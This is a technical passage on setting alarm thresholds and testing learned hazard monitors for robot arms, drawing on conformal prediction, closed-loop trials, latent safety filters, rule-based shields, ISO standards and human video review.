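A false alarm from Safe-Guard makes the arm retreat, which takes 1.4 seconds on average in simulation. If a toppled mug takes someone 70 seconds to tidy up, the threshold is 1.4/(1.4 + 70), or about 2%. If the accident is only as bad as the stop, the threshold is 50%. A knife moving towards a hand could do so much harm that the arm should stop at almost any risk, so a single threshold for all hazards is a compromise. The formula also assumes that stopping prevents the accident, which isn't true if the mug is already falling.

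The probability has to be calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the chunks with p = 0.02 really do cause a hazard. Raw network scores often fail this test. Shan and colleagues trained one version of Safe-Guard three times, changing only the random seed, and the thresholds they selected on held-out data were 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10. They also trained it on equal numbers of hazardous and safe chunks, which pushes the scores up. If q is the score from such balanced training and π is the real share of hazardous chunks, the corrected probability p satisfies

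p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] · [π / (1 − π)].

With π = 2%, a score of 0.40 corresponds to a probability of only 1.3%, even if the network is otherwise perfectly calibrated.

An engineer can avoid the problem by running the robot at several thresholds and measuring the costs directly. Shan and colleagues did this in 160 simulated trials:

| Threshold | Chunks rejected | Trials with a hazard | Retreat time per trial |
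|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 1.0 s |
| 0.40 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 1.8 s |
| 0.30 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 3.2 s |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 prevented hazards in seven trials and added about 18 seconds of retreating for each hazard prevented. Lowering it further to 0.30 prevented hazards in four more trials and added about 56 seconds for each. A threshold of 0.30 therefore suits someone who would accept a minute's delay to avoid an accident. These times are rough estimates because each is based on so few trials.

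### Conformal prediction

Developers often decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then use conformal prediction to set the threshold from held-out cases. They do this without estimating how much harm a false alarm or a missed failure would do.

Take nine successful episodes that played no part in training, and note the highest risk score in each:

0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40, 0.62.

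Suppose the developer accepts a false alarm in 20% of successful episodes, so α = 0.2. With n calibration episodes, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is 0.40. If a tenth successful episode is added from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It exceeds 0.40 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. This holds for any score distribution and any quality of predictor.

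With α = 0.05, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. A 5% limit needs at least 19 successful episodes, and a 2% limit needs at least 49. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 for each calibration on their physical arm, so they could not set a limit below about 7%.

The 20% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A different set of nine episodes would give a different threshold. In this example, about 44% of possible calibration sets lead to an actual false alarm rate above 20%, and the rest lead to lower rates, which bring the average down to 20%. The actual rate varies less from set to set when each set contains more episodes.

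### A threshold that changes during the episode

Risk scores often drift upwards even when nothing is wrong. For example, the running total in the two-layer variant of *SAFE* can only rise. A fixed threshold that is high enough for the end of an episode may therefore be far too high for the beginning.

*SAFE* and Foresight, the long-task detector of Zhang and colleagues, therefore use functional conformal prediction, which gives every step its own threshold:

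δ_t = μ_t + q̂ · σ_t.

Here μ_t is the mean score of the successful calibration episodes at step t, and σ_t describes how widely their scores vary at that step. To find the multiplier q̂, the method computes the largest relative deviation in each calibration episode i,

R_i = max_t (s_t − μ_t) / σ_t,

and takes the value that a share 1 − α of these deviations do not exceed. Suppose q̂ is 2.5. If the mean is 0.10 and the spread 0.04 at step 10, the threshold there is 0.20. If they are 0.30 and 0.10 at step 50, it is 0.55. A score of 0.35 would raise an alarm at step 10 but not at step 50.

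Because R_i covers the whole episode, so does the guarantee. If a new successful episode resembles the calibration episodes, the probability that its score reaches the threshold at any step is at most α. (Strictly, μ_t and σ_t should come from different episodes than q̂. Zhang and colleagues' formulas use the same ones for the mean and for q̂, which makes the calibration episodes look slightly more typical than a new one.)

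The guarantee does not limit missed failures or missed hazards. At α = 0.1, a monitor that drew its scores at random would satisfy it by raising an alarm in about 10% of successes, but it would also raise one in only about 10% of failures. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on α, the detection rate and how often the robot fails. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", but this does not mean that 95% of alarms are genuine when α is 5%.

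The guarantee requires the calibration episodes and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. A new task, camera position or policy breaks this condition. *SAFE* calibrates on familiar tasks and tests on new ones, where the guarantee does not apply. When Podolinsky and colleagues set a band of this kind to allow 30% false alarms, the average rate was 27.8% on familiar tasks and 54.1% on new ones.

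If the calibration set for a hazard monitor includes unsafe successes, such as the coffee-can episode, the method treats their high scores as false alarms and raises the threshold to avoid them. The developer therefore has to calibrate on episodes without hazards, which requires hazard labels.

### Limiting both kinds of error

Podolinsky and colleagues try to limit missed failures as well as false alarms. For their probe, VLA-TuG, they set a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures that the probe must flag by the moment of failure. They use a statistical method called Learn then Test to look for thresholds that meet both targets.

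The method tests 181 candidate thresholds. For each, it calculates the probability of results at least as good as those observed if the true error rate were at the limit. It accepts the threshold only if this probability is no more than 0.25% for both kinds of error, a cutoff strict enough to account for the many candidates. With 80 successful calibration episodes and a 20% limit on false alarms, a threshold can pass with at most six false alarms, or 7.5%. If no threshold passes, the method returns none. Otherwise, with 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both limits on episodes exchangeable with the calibration set.

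The researchers tested this in 14 runs on the simulated LIBERO-X tasks. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run where the method accepted a threshold. On unseen tasks, where no guarantee applies, they report that the bounds held in up to 86% of runs, against at most 21% for the two conformal baselines. The table below shows some of the results behind this claim. Its last two columns show how often the conformal methods kept to the same false alarm limit.

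| Targets: false alarms at most / failures caught in time at least | Runs with an accepted threshold | False alarm target held | Detection target held | Highest-score conformal | Time-varying band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% / 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 30% / 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% / 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

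The 86% covers only false alarms and represents six of seven runs. In one of the two rows where it appears, the method guaranteed catching only 15% of failures in time. The 21% applies to the highest-score method at limits of 15% and above, but the time-varying band reached 29%. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the two conformal methods stayed within the limit in 50% and 36% of runs, while Learn then Test did not accept a threshold in any run.

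Much of VLA-TuG's advantage comes from raising alarms more cautiously. With the 20% / 35% targets, it averaged 15.5% false alarms on unseen tasks and caught 37.0% of failures in time. The highest-score conformal method, set to allow 10% false alarms, averaged 15.6% false alarms and caught 35.3% of failures in time. These averages cover different numbers of runs, but they suggest that a developer could get a similar result by setting a stricter false-alarm limit for the conformal method.

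On familiar tasks, the highest-score method kept its false alarm rate within the set limit in only 57% to 71% of runs, which Podolinsky and colleagues describe as a false sense of safety. But this is roughly what conformal prediction guarantees, because the guarantee covers the average across runs. At a 20% limit, the average false alarm rate was 19.2%. A developer installing one threshold on one robot has good reason to prefer a guarantee about that particular threshold, and a method that returns no threshold when there is too little data to support the guarantee.

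Guaranteeing a limit on the false-alarm rate takes many successful calibration episodes. With 13, about as many as were available from the physical arm, even a probe with no false alarms could not be shown to meet a limit below 37%. A 5% limit would require at least 117. The detection target applies to task failures, so meeting it doesn't limit how often the probe misses hazards.

### When hazards are rare

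One version of Safe-Guard detected 92.5% of the hazardous chunks in Shan and colleagues' blind set and raised false alarms on 8.1% of the non-hazardous ones. Hazardous chunks made up 45% of the set, and 90% of the alarms were genuine.

Now suppose that only 2% of chunks are hazardous. Of 10,000 chunks, 200 are hazardous, and the monitor flags 185 of them. It also flags 794 of the 9,800 safe ones. Only 185 of its 979 alarms are genuine, or about 19%. In general,

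share of genuine alarms = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of hazardous chunks, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate.

A hazard rate of 2% is realistic. In 400 simulated trials with another version of Safe-Guard, the policy proposed 9,936 chunks, and replaying each one showed that 178 (1.8%) were hazardous. The monitor rejected 666 chunks, of which 146 were hazardous, so 22% of its alarms were genuine. In a similar run with the version that had a 92.5% detection rate, 20.5% of alarms were genuine, but the detection rate fell to 79.3%.

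Four false alarms for every genuine one may be acceptable if the robot responds to each alarm by retreating. Each retreat takes 1.4 seconds, so the false alarms add about six seconds for each hazard caught. If every alarm summoned a person instead, people might soon find the alarms a nuisance and start to ignore them.

Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the minimum share of alarms that are genuine from their two targets. For the 20% / 35% targets, the minimum is 71%, but about 58% of their calibration episodes were failures. If the robot failed in only 5% of episodes, the minimum for the same targets would be 8%.

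### Errors that come in clusters

If false alarms were independent across chunks, the 8.1% false alarm rate per chunk would produce at least one alarm in 82% of safe 20-chunk episodes (1 − 0.919²⁰ ≈ 0.82). To reduce that share to 10%, the monitor could flag only about 0.5% of safe chunks.

Real errors are correlated because neighbouring chunks share the same objects, lighting and camera angle. If a shiny bowl causes a false alarm in one chunk, it will probably still be in view in the next. If errors were fully correlated, the monitor would flag every chunk in 8.1% of safe episodes and none in the rest. If they were independent, it would flag at least one chunk in 82% of safe episodes. Both cases average 1.6 false alarms per safe episode. The true share of safe episodes with an alarm should lie between 8.1% and 82%.

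When false alarms cluster, many episodes have none, but others can become impossible to complete because the robot may repeatedly back away from the same harmless scene. In simulation, Safe-Guard brings the robot to a protective stop after three consecutive rejections.

Missed hazards can cluster too. Suppose a dangerous movement extends over two chunks and the monitor misses 7.5% of hazardous chunks. If its errors were independent, it would miss both chunks only 0.6% of the time. If the same weakness causes both errors, it could miss both nearly 7.5% of the time, and the second check would add almost nothing. The 178 hazardous proposals in the 400 trials were also clustered, occurring in only 105 trials, partly because the policy often proposed a similar chunk after a retreat.

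Test results are less certain for the same reason. The 1,352 cases in the blind set come from 319 scenes, so they carry less information than 1,352 unrelated cases would.

Calibrating the alarm threshold on whole episodes accounts for any clustering of false alarms within an episode. Both conformal methods do this by reducing each episode to its highest score or its largest deviation, so they don't need to assume that false alarms within an episode are independent.

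### Thresholds in published results

AUC alone doesn't show whether an alarm threshold is well chosen. Kimi K3, one of the general-purpose AI models that Shan and colleagues asked to judge robot actions, had an AUC of 0.81. But when they counted a stated probability of at least 50% as an alarm, it detected only 48% of the hazards.

Choosing the threshold on the test data causes the opposite problem, because fitting it to chance features of those data inflates the result. Shan and colleagues fixed Safe-Guard's threshold on separate data. They also calculated scores for Safe-Guard and three of the general models using the best threshold for the 300 test cases, which raised balanced accuracy by at most 2 points. The gain could be larger with fewer cases or a worse starting threshold.

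Zhang and colleagues computed Foresight's thresholds on separate calibration episodes, but the balanced accuracy they report is the best cross-validated result from 15 values of α between 2% and 90%. It measures how well the detector can do with a well-chosen α, which may differ from what a developer would get on new episodes after fixing α in advance. The comparison with other methods is still reasonably fair because each had the same choice of α.

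An α chosen this way also may not match the false-alarm rate a developer can tolerate. The values selected for Foresight were 2% on LIBERO-Long, 2% on ManiSkill-Long and 20% on BEHAVIOR-1K. A developer who could tolerate false alarms in only 5% of episodes could not use the last setting. The calibration sets were also too small to support the 2% limits, which require 49 successful episodes. Zhang and colleagues' data split implies about 25 for LIBERO-Long and about 10 for ManiSkill-Long, which can support limits no stricter than about 4% and 9%, respectively.

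Balanced test sets are useful for comparing detectors, but they don't reflect how rare failures may be in practice. Zhang and colleagues collected equal numbers of successes and failures on BEHAVIOR-1K, and *SAFE* did the same on its physical arm. Foresight's balanced accuracy of 78% on BEHAVIOR-1K could come from detecting 58% of failures with 2% false alarms, or 76% with 20% false alarms. If one episode in twenty fails, about 60% of alarms are correct in the first case and 17% in the second. A developer needs both error rates, measured at a threshold fixed before the test, to tell which case applies.

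## Testing a monitor that can stop the robot

Most of the tests so far score a monitor on fixed cases, each with a proposed chunk and a recorded outcome. Once the monitor can stop the arm, its verdicts also affect what happens next, including which cases it judges, and accuracy on fixed cases doesn't measure these effects. When Safe-Guard rejects a chunk in simulation, the arm keeps its grip and moves back towards the start of the last chunk it carried out. The policy then proposes a different movement or nearly the same dangerous one. The retreat itself can knock something over or leave the arm in a position the policy rarely saw in its demonstrations.

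To show that a monitor's judgment prevents accidents, researchers have to compare it with a monitor that rejects chunks equally often but at random. Counting accidents alone isn't enough, because any monitor that stops the robot often will prevent some. Rejecting half the chunks at random would stop about half of the hazardous ones, and rejecting every chunk would prevent nearly all accidents, along with all useful work.

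### Random rejection as a control

Shan and colleagues made this comparison on four simulated tasks: arranging blocks by size, passing a block from one arm to the other, hanging up a mug and stacking two blocks. Safe-Guard had trained on these tasks, but the scenes were new. The researchers ran each condition 20 times per task in clean scenes and 20 times in randomised ones, using the same starting scenes for every condition. Safe-Guard rejected 5.4% of the chunks, so they set the control to reject each chunk with a probability of 5.4% and matched the other learned monitors to the same rejection rate. They also built a perfect detector, which uses simulator replays to reject exactly the chunks that cause a hazard.

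| Execution | Hazardous trials, clean | Hazardous trials, randomised | Task success, clean | Task success, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 21.3% | 27.5% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| Random rejection | 18.8% | 25.0% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Safe-Guard without the imagined future | 12.5% | 16.3% | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 11.3% | 15.0% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Safe-Guard | 6.3% | 10.0% | 88.8% | 82.5% |
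| Perfect detector | 2.5% | 3.8% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

Across both kinds of scene, 39 of 160 trials were hazardous with the policy alone, 35 with random rejection, 13 with Safe-Guard and 5 with the perfect detector. The drop from 39 to 35 could easily be chance, so Safe-Guard's much larger reduction must come from which chunks it rejects. Task success did not fall, but the apparent gain in clean scenes was only two trials out of 80.

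The clean-scene figure of 6.3% represents only five trials, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 14%. A larger run used 400 randomised trials for each condition, again with matching starting scenes. In that run, 27.0% of trials were hazardous with the policy alone, 15.3% with the ContactGuard-style monitor and 10.8% with Safe-Guard. Two more versions of Safe-Guard, trained with different random seeds, had hazardous trial rates of 11.5% and 11.8%, so the result does not depend on a single training run. On four tasks absent from its training data, Safe-Guard reduced hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%. It rejected 61.5% of the hazardous chunks on those tasks, compared with 79.3% on the tasks it was trained on.

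In the larger run, offline scores were also a poor guide to how much each monitor reduced hazardous trials. A detector trained without failure examples had a balanced accuracy of 63.8% on the blind set, about 24 points below the ContactGuard-style monitor. With that detector, 79 of the 400 trials were still hazardous, compared with 62 for the ContactGuard-style monitor. Safe-Guard was only about 4 points ahead of the ContactGuard-style monitor on the blind set, yet an earlier version of Safe-Guard left just 39 hazardous trials. This may be partly because all the monitors were set to nearly the same rejection rate in the closed-loop test, while each used its own threshold offline.

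The hazard counts in simulation come from the same kind of rules that labelled Safe-Guard's training data, so they have the same gaps, and nobody checked them against video.

### Contacts, drops and delayed accidents

A conventional alternative is to calculate the space that the arm will sweep through and reject any chunk in which that space overlaps an obstacle. Shan and colleagues gave this check the simulator's exact shapes and positions, which a physical robot would have to estimate. They added limits on joint position and speed, and widened the safety margin until the check rejected as many chunks as Safe-Guard did. The table counts trials by their first hazardous event, and its Safe-Guard results are from the earlier version.

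| Execution | Contact | Loss of support | All hazardous trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52 | 56 | 108 of 400 |
| Geometric check | 11 | 49 | 60 of 400 |
| Safe-Guard | 14 | 25 | 39 of 400 |
| Geometric check or Safe-Guard | 9 | 27 | 36 of 400 |

The geometric check prevented most contacts but few drops, as its offline results suggested. Safe-Guard prevented nearly as many contacts and more than half of the drops. Combining the two at the same overall rejection rate prevented almost no additional contacts or drops.

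Shan and colleagues replayed the 39 remaining hazardous trials to find out why Safe-Guard had not prevented them. In 22, Safe-Guard had accepted the chunk that caused the accident. In another 12, the accident happened even if the robot held still, so an earlier chunk must have led to it. For example, an object might tip over after the gripper has released it and moved away. Two accidents began during a retreat or a protective stop, and the cause of the other three was unclear.

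The perfect detector also missed accidents that began after an accepted chunk had ended, so 5 of the 160 trials were still hazardous. A check that covers only about the next second cannot prevent such accidents, however accurate it is. On these four tasks, though, missed detections were a larger problem than the short horizon.

### Staged accidents on a physical arm

For the physical test, Shan and colleagues set up three situations in which a UR7e arm would often cause an accident. A bottle stood in the arm's path, a cup stood near the edge of the table, or the software lowered the planned approach by 3 cm so that the fingertips would hit the table. Each situation had 20 layouts with the hazard and 20 control layouts without it. A toppled bottle, a fallen cup or a table contact above 15 newtons counted as an accident. The two observers judged the runs from video and a log from the wrist's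 force sensor, without knowing which monitor was running. They agreed on 98% of the verdicts.

| Execution | Hazards in 60 runs | False alarms in 60 controls |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 43 | – |
| Collision check with a depth camera | 19 | 9 |
| Safe-Guard without the imagined future | 13 | 4 |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 11 | 5 |
| Safe-Guard | 6 | 3 |
| Safe-Guard, physical training data only | 23 | 12 |
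| Safe-Guard, simulated training data only | 25 | 7 |

The robot also completed its task more often in the hazardous layouts, in 44 of 60 runs with Safe-Guard compared with 18 without a monitor. Runs with Safe-Guard took 2.6 seconds longer on average. The tests on the arm had no random-rejection control, but the low number of false alarms suggests that Safe-Guard was not stopping the robot indiscriminately. The ContactGuard-style monitor and the two versions with restricted training data were tested later than the others, so some of the differences could reflect changes in the setup over time.

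These results do not show how often the arm would cause an accident in ordinary work, because the researchers chose situations where 72% of unmonitored runs went wrong. The lowered approach also resembles the altered movements in Safe-Guard's training data. In a separate test on five ordinary tasks, the robot succeeded in 75.5% of 200 trials without Safe-Guard and 74.0% with it. That difference is three trials, so any reduction in task success was too small for the test to detect.

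### States in which no action helps

Some accidents become unavoidable well before they are visible. If a robot yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, slowing down afterwards may not stop the sweets from sliding out. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a monitor for such cases, called a latent safety filter.

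They first train a classifier ℓ on labelled images of visible failures, such as sweets on the table. It assigns each latent state z a number, which is negative if the state is a failure. The states with negative numbers form the learned failure set. A second network then learns a value function V, which should satisfy

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) },

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. The minimum keeps track of the worst point along the way, and the maximum assumes that the robot always takes the best available action. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does, at least according to the world model.

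Suppose a robot is reaching between two standing blocks, and ℓ is 1 while they stand, 0.5 while they tip and −1 once they have fallen. If every action from the tipping state leads to a fall, the value of that state is min(0.5, −1) = −1, although nothing has fallen yet. The standing state has a value of 1 if the robot can still back away and leave the blocks upright.

The second network learns these values by trial and error inside the world model, so this stage of training causes no real spills. In practice, the equation also includes a discount factor to ensure a unique solution. The same training produces a safety policy, which is trained to choose the action with the highest value. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the state that the next action would produce. If that state's value is above a small positive margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy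 takes over.

Nakamura and colleagues tested a safety filter in simulation with a robot that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recorded attempt, the classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, while the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. In 50 trials each, a red block fell 18 times without the filter (36%) and 10 times with it (20%), a difference that could still be due to chance. The robot completed the task in all the other trials. A safety critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues was harder to tune. With a risk limit of 0.1, 28% of trials had an accident. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduced this to 22%, but in another 70% of trials the robot never lifted the block.

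For the physical test, a Franka arm handled an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers deliberately trained a poor policy to lift the bag by its closed end, using demonstrations in which the bag was sealed on the inside. Without the filter, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15 runs, and in 3 of those it lost only one. A good policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

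The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&Ms. Those bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model had not learned how such bags move. With one M&Ms bag, the filter began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it.

Several later papers address such weaknesses. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat high uncertainty in the world model as a sign of possible danger and test this on a Franka arm. *When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with errors in the world model that can carry over into the value function. Its filter compares each prediction with the state inferred from the next observation, then uses the lowest value among states within the range of recent errors,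 so it is more cautious when the world model has been wrong. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), also led by Nakamura, replaces the abrupt switch to a safety policy with gradual corrections and reports twice the task-completion rate of earlier switching methods.

Safe-Guard predicts only about a second ahead, while the value function estimates whether any later sequence of actions could still avoid failure. The value function could therefore in principle prevent the delayed accidents that Safe-Guard cannot. However, it depends on a long chain of predictions and on a safety policy good enough to carry out the actions that avoid failure. The two methods have not been tested on the same tasks. Predicting further ahead would have helped little in the four tasks of Shan and colleagues, but it should matter more for bags, liquids and stacks, where an early mistake can take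 several seconds to show.

### Guarantees and measured risk

Shan and colleagues describe their system as "safety-aware" but state that Safe-Guard gives no safety guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues say much the same of their filter. Reachability theory can prove that a robot stays safe when its dynamics are known, but that proof does not hold for a learned classifier, world model and value function, which may all contain errors. The case for using such monitors therefore rests on measured reductions in risk.

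In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use conformal prediction to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They calibrate it on held-out hazards, whereas the methods described earlier used successful episodes. To limit the probability of missing a new hazard to δ, they sort the risk scores of the n held-out hazards and set the threshold at the k-th lowest, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 19 hazards and δ = 5%, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The guarantee depends on the same conditions as other conformal guarantees, and preventing an accident also requires a backup movement that keeps the robot safe.

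A low limit on missed hazards can make the filter reject many safe actions. To measure this effect, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose one cell holds 60 safe examples and no hazards, another holds 30 safe examples and 5 hazards, and a third holds 10 safe examples and 40 hazards. The overlap is (30 + 10)/100, or 40%. A filter that treats all examples in a cell alike must reject at least those 40 safe examples to block every recorded hazard. A trained classifier may separate some safe examples from hazards within a cell, but it cannot distinguish two situations that the encoder turns into the same latent state.

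In a simulated navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had less overlap than a standard world model or one trained partly on safety labels. At the same limit on missed hazards, its filter blocked the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals. This result has not yet been shown to carry over to robot arms.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) argue that a learned model should not provide the safety guarantee. In their system, a policy and other planners propose up to 16 action chunks, and a world model ranks them by predicted progress and risk. The world model uses a JEPA, a network that predicts future latent states instead of images. A separate program, the shield, then removes every chunk that breaks a fixed rule. The rules cover collisions with mapped obstacles, joint limits, speed, stability and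 whether the robot could still brake in time. If no chunk passes, the robot stops, backs up, replans or calls a person.

Zhong and colleagues point out that a large penalty for predicted collisions could not replace the shield, because a badly wrong model might predict no collision, and then the penalty would never apply. The shield takes 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, compared with a median of 590 milliseconds for the whole decision, and it keeps working if the world model fails.

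They tested the parts separately in simulation on LIBERO-Long, with 600 episodes for each configuration:

| Configuration | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Episodes in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield alone | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned ranking alone | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Learned ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |
| Random choice and shield | 31% | 7% | 22% |

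The shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. Adding the learned ranking to the shield raised task success by 7 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop in collisions from 4% to 3% is too small to support a conclusion. The full system's 3-point lead in success over the learned ranking alone was not statistically significant either. Zhong and colleagues did not test the system on a physical robot.

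Even with the shield, collisions happened in 3% to 7% of episodes. Zhong and colleagues prove that every executed chunk passes the shield's rules, which does not guarantee that the robot never hits anything. The proof does not cover a transparent obstacle that the sensor misses, a load that changes the braking distance or a person who steps in after the check. Choosing at random among the permitted chunks produced more collisions than the shield alone, which could not have happened if the rules excluded every collision.

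The shield also has few rules about grip and support. In Shan and colleagues' experiment, 49 of 56 drops still happened with a geometric check that had exact positions. A shield of this kind could stop the arm from hitting the bottle on the coffee can, but it would probably let the robot lift the can from under the bottle. Because a shield alone would give almost no protection against such hazards, there is good reason to run a predictor alongside it, even though the predictor's measured error rate is not a guarantee.

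### What robot-safety standards require

Industrial safety engineers use "safety function" more narrowly, to mean a function, such as an emergency stop, that reduces a specific risk. Two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards list the functions required for industrial robots: ISO 10218-1 (2025) for the robot itself and ISO 10218-2 (2025) for its installation and use. Both have sections on how reliably a safety function must work, how the system must detect faults, and how to verify and validate the result.

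According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a protective stop needs performance level d by default, on a scale from a to e, and an emergency stop needs level c. Designers can use other levels if they carry out a more extensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing these levels as informative (guidance only), but ISO's table of contents lists it as normative (binding). In September 2026 the European Union recognised both parts of the standard, so manufacturers who follow them can presume they meet the matching requirements of its Machinery Directive.

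Another standard, ISO 13849-1 (2023), explains how to show that a control system reaches its required safety level. The engineer specifies the safety function and determines the level it needs, then assesses the system's structure, the expected time to a dangerous failure, how many faults the system detects, and whether one cause could disable several parts at once. The standard also has requirements for software and design errors, and validation must include analysis and testing. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that stops a safety function from operating when needed, or makes it less likely to operate. The level is measured by the probability of such a failure per hour.

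Performance level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. In the run that left 39 hazardous trials, Safe-Guard accepted 32 hazardous chunks in about two and a half hours of simulated movement, or roughly 13 per hour. The comparison is loose because Shan and colleagues chose tasks with frequent accidents, and many of their hazards would not injure anyone. The standard's calculation also suits component faults better than a network's wrong prediction about a grip. But these differences are far too small to account for a gap of about ten million to one. Shan and colleagues call the halt after three rejections a protective stop, but they did not test it against any performance level.

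A factory could still use a predictor to reduce breakages while relying on separate, validated functions to protect people. ISO 10218 applies to workplaces where the public has restricted access or none, and the people near the robot are working adults. It doesn't cover a robot that puts away groceries in a family kitchen.

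## Having people judge episodes from video

A monitor's measured error rates are only as reliable as the verdicts used to calculate them. People usually supply those verdicts from video when the arm is physical, while in simulation they more often check a sample of verdicts produced by a program. Published checks tend to report well above 90% agreement between reviewers and the program, but the figure depends on which episodes the reviewers watched, what the researchers asked them, and whether they could already see the program's verdict.

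### Choosing the episodes

Reviewers who watch only the episodes a program flagged can find its false alarms but not the hazards it missed. A sample that includes unflagged episodes can still mislead if the two groups are sampled at different rates and the results aren't weighted to correct for it. Suppose a program judges 10,000 episodes and flags 200. Reviewers watch 100 of the flagged episodes and confirm 90 as hazards, then watch 300 of the rest and find 3 more. Within the sample, the program caught 90 of 93 hazards, or 97%. But each flagged episode in the sample represents two episodes, while each unflagged one represents about 33. After weighting, the estimate is that the program caught about 180 hazards and missed about 98, a detection rate of 65%. The estimate of 98 is based on only three observed hazards, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

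A useful sample therefore includes many randomly chosen episodes that the program passed, and the analyst weights the results. It should also cover different policies and outcomes, since one policy may mostly drop objects while another mostly collides with them. Luo and colleagues drew 240 episodes from their benchmark across policies, prompts and outcomes, with 80 from each of three task groups (danger in the starting scene, along the way, or in the final scene).

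### What to ask, show and hide

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI models as controllers of a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes, such as one with a cat in the path of a microwave door. A program uses the simulator's state to determine whether the harm occurred. To check the program, three graduate students each watched 100 episodes alone. They saw the video, the instruction and a description of the harm, and answered only whether that harm had occurred.

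A narrow question like this gets consistent answers but limits what the reviewer reports. Luo and colleagues likewise gave their reviewers the safety requirement for each task. If the robot knocks over a glass that the requirement doesn't mention, both the program and a reviewer who follows the instructions will pass the episode, and it will count as agreement. An open question at the end ("Did anything else happen that you would have wanted to prevent?") would let the reviewer report the glass. Its answers belong in a separate column because reviewers will disagree more about them.

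Reviewers need enough camera views to see around the arm, and controls to pause, slow down and step through frames. Huang and colleagues built a viewer that plays the original video beside a reconstruction from the recorded simulator state. Both show the same three camera views, and one slider controls them together. If the labels will also be used to measure how early a predictor gave warning, reviewers have to mark when the trouble began, which can be hard even frame by frame. In *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of physical errors in AI-generated robot videos, an annotator looked for the first frame in which an object moved without plausible contact, and found one in 75 of 80 videos already labelled as containing the error. For gradual changes of shape, the annotator marked an interval instead.

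Reviewers should not see the program's verdict until they have answered, as in the studies by Luo and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues. At least two people should judge each episode without seeing each other's answers, because with only one reviewer there is no way to tell how much the label depends on who was watching.

Reviewers also need a way to record that they can't tell. If they must answer yes or no when the arm blocks the camera, their guess is recorded as if it were a real judgment. Huang and colleagues' viewer offers four answers: confirmed, disputed, unsure and unverifiable. Yang and colleagues let annotators mark a label as unsure, then excluded seven such videos from three of their tests. For changes in the robot's shape, they also excluded 22 videos on which the annotators still disagreed after discussion. Excluding unclear cases is reasonable, but it makes any automatic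 detector look better than it would on all the videos. A careful analyst reports how many cases were unclear and computes the results twice, counting those cases once as hazards and once as safe.

Agreement is measured before annotators discuss their labels, because after a discussion that settles every difference it is 100% by construction. Yang and colleagues computed agreement from the annotators' separate labels, then had them settle their differences.

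### Cohen's kappa

Two judges who both call nearly everything unsafe will agree most of the time without looking at the videos. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of cases on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share expected if each judge kept the same overall rate of "unsafe" verdicts but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, which Yang and colleagues also use, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

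Luo and colleagues report their program's precision and recall as percentages, using the human labels as the reference. They don't give counts, so the counts below are reconstructed. No other whole numbers fit all the percentages.

| Where the danger lies | Both flag | Program alone | People alone | Neither | Agreement | Kappa |
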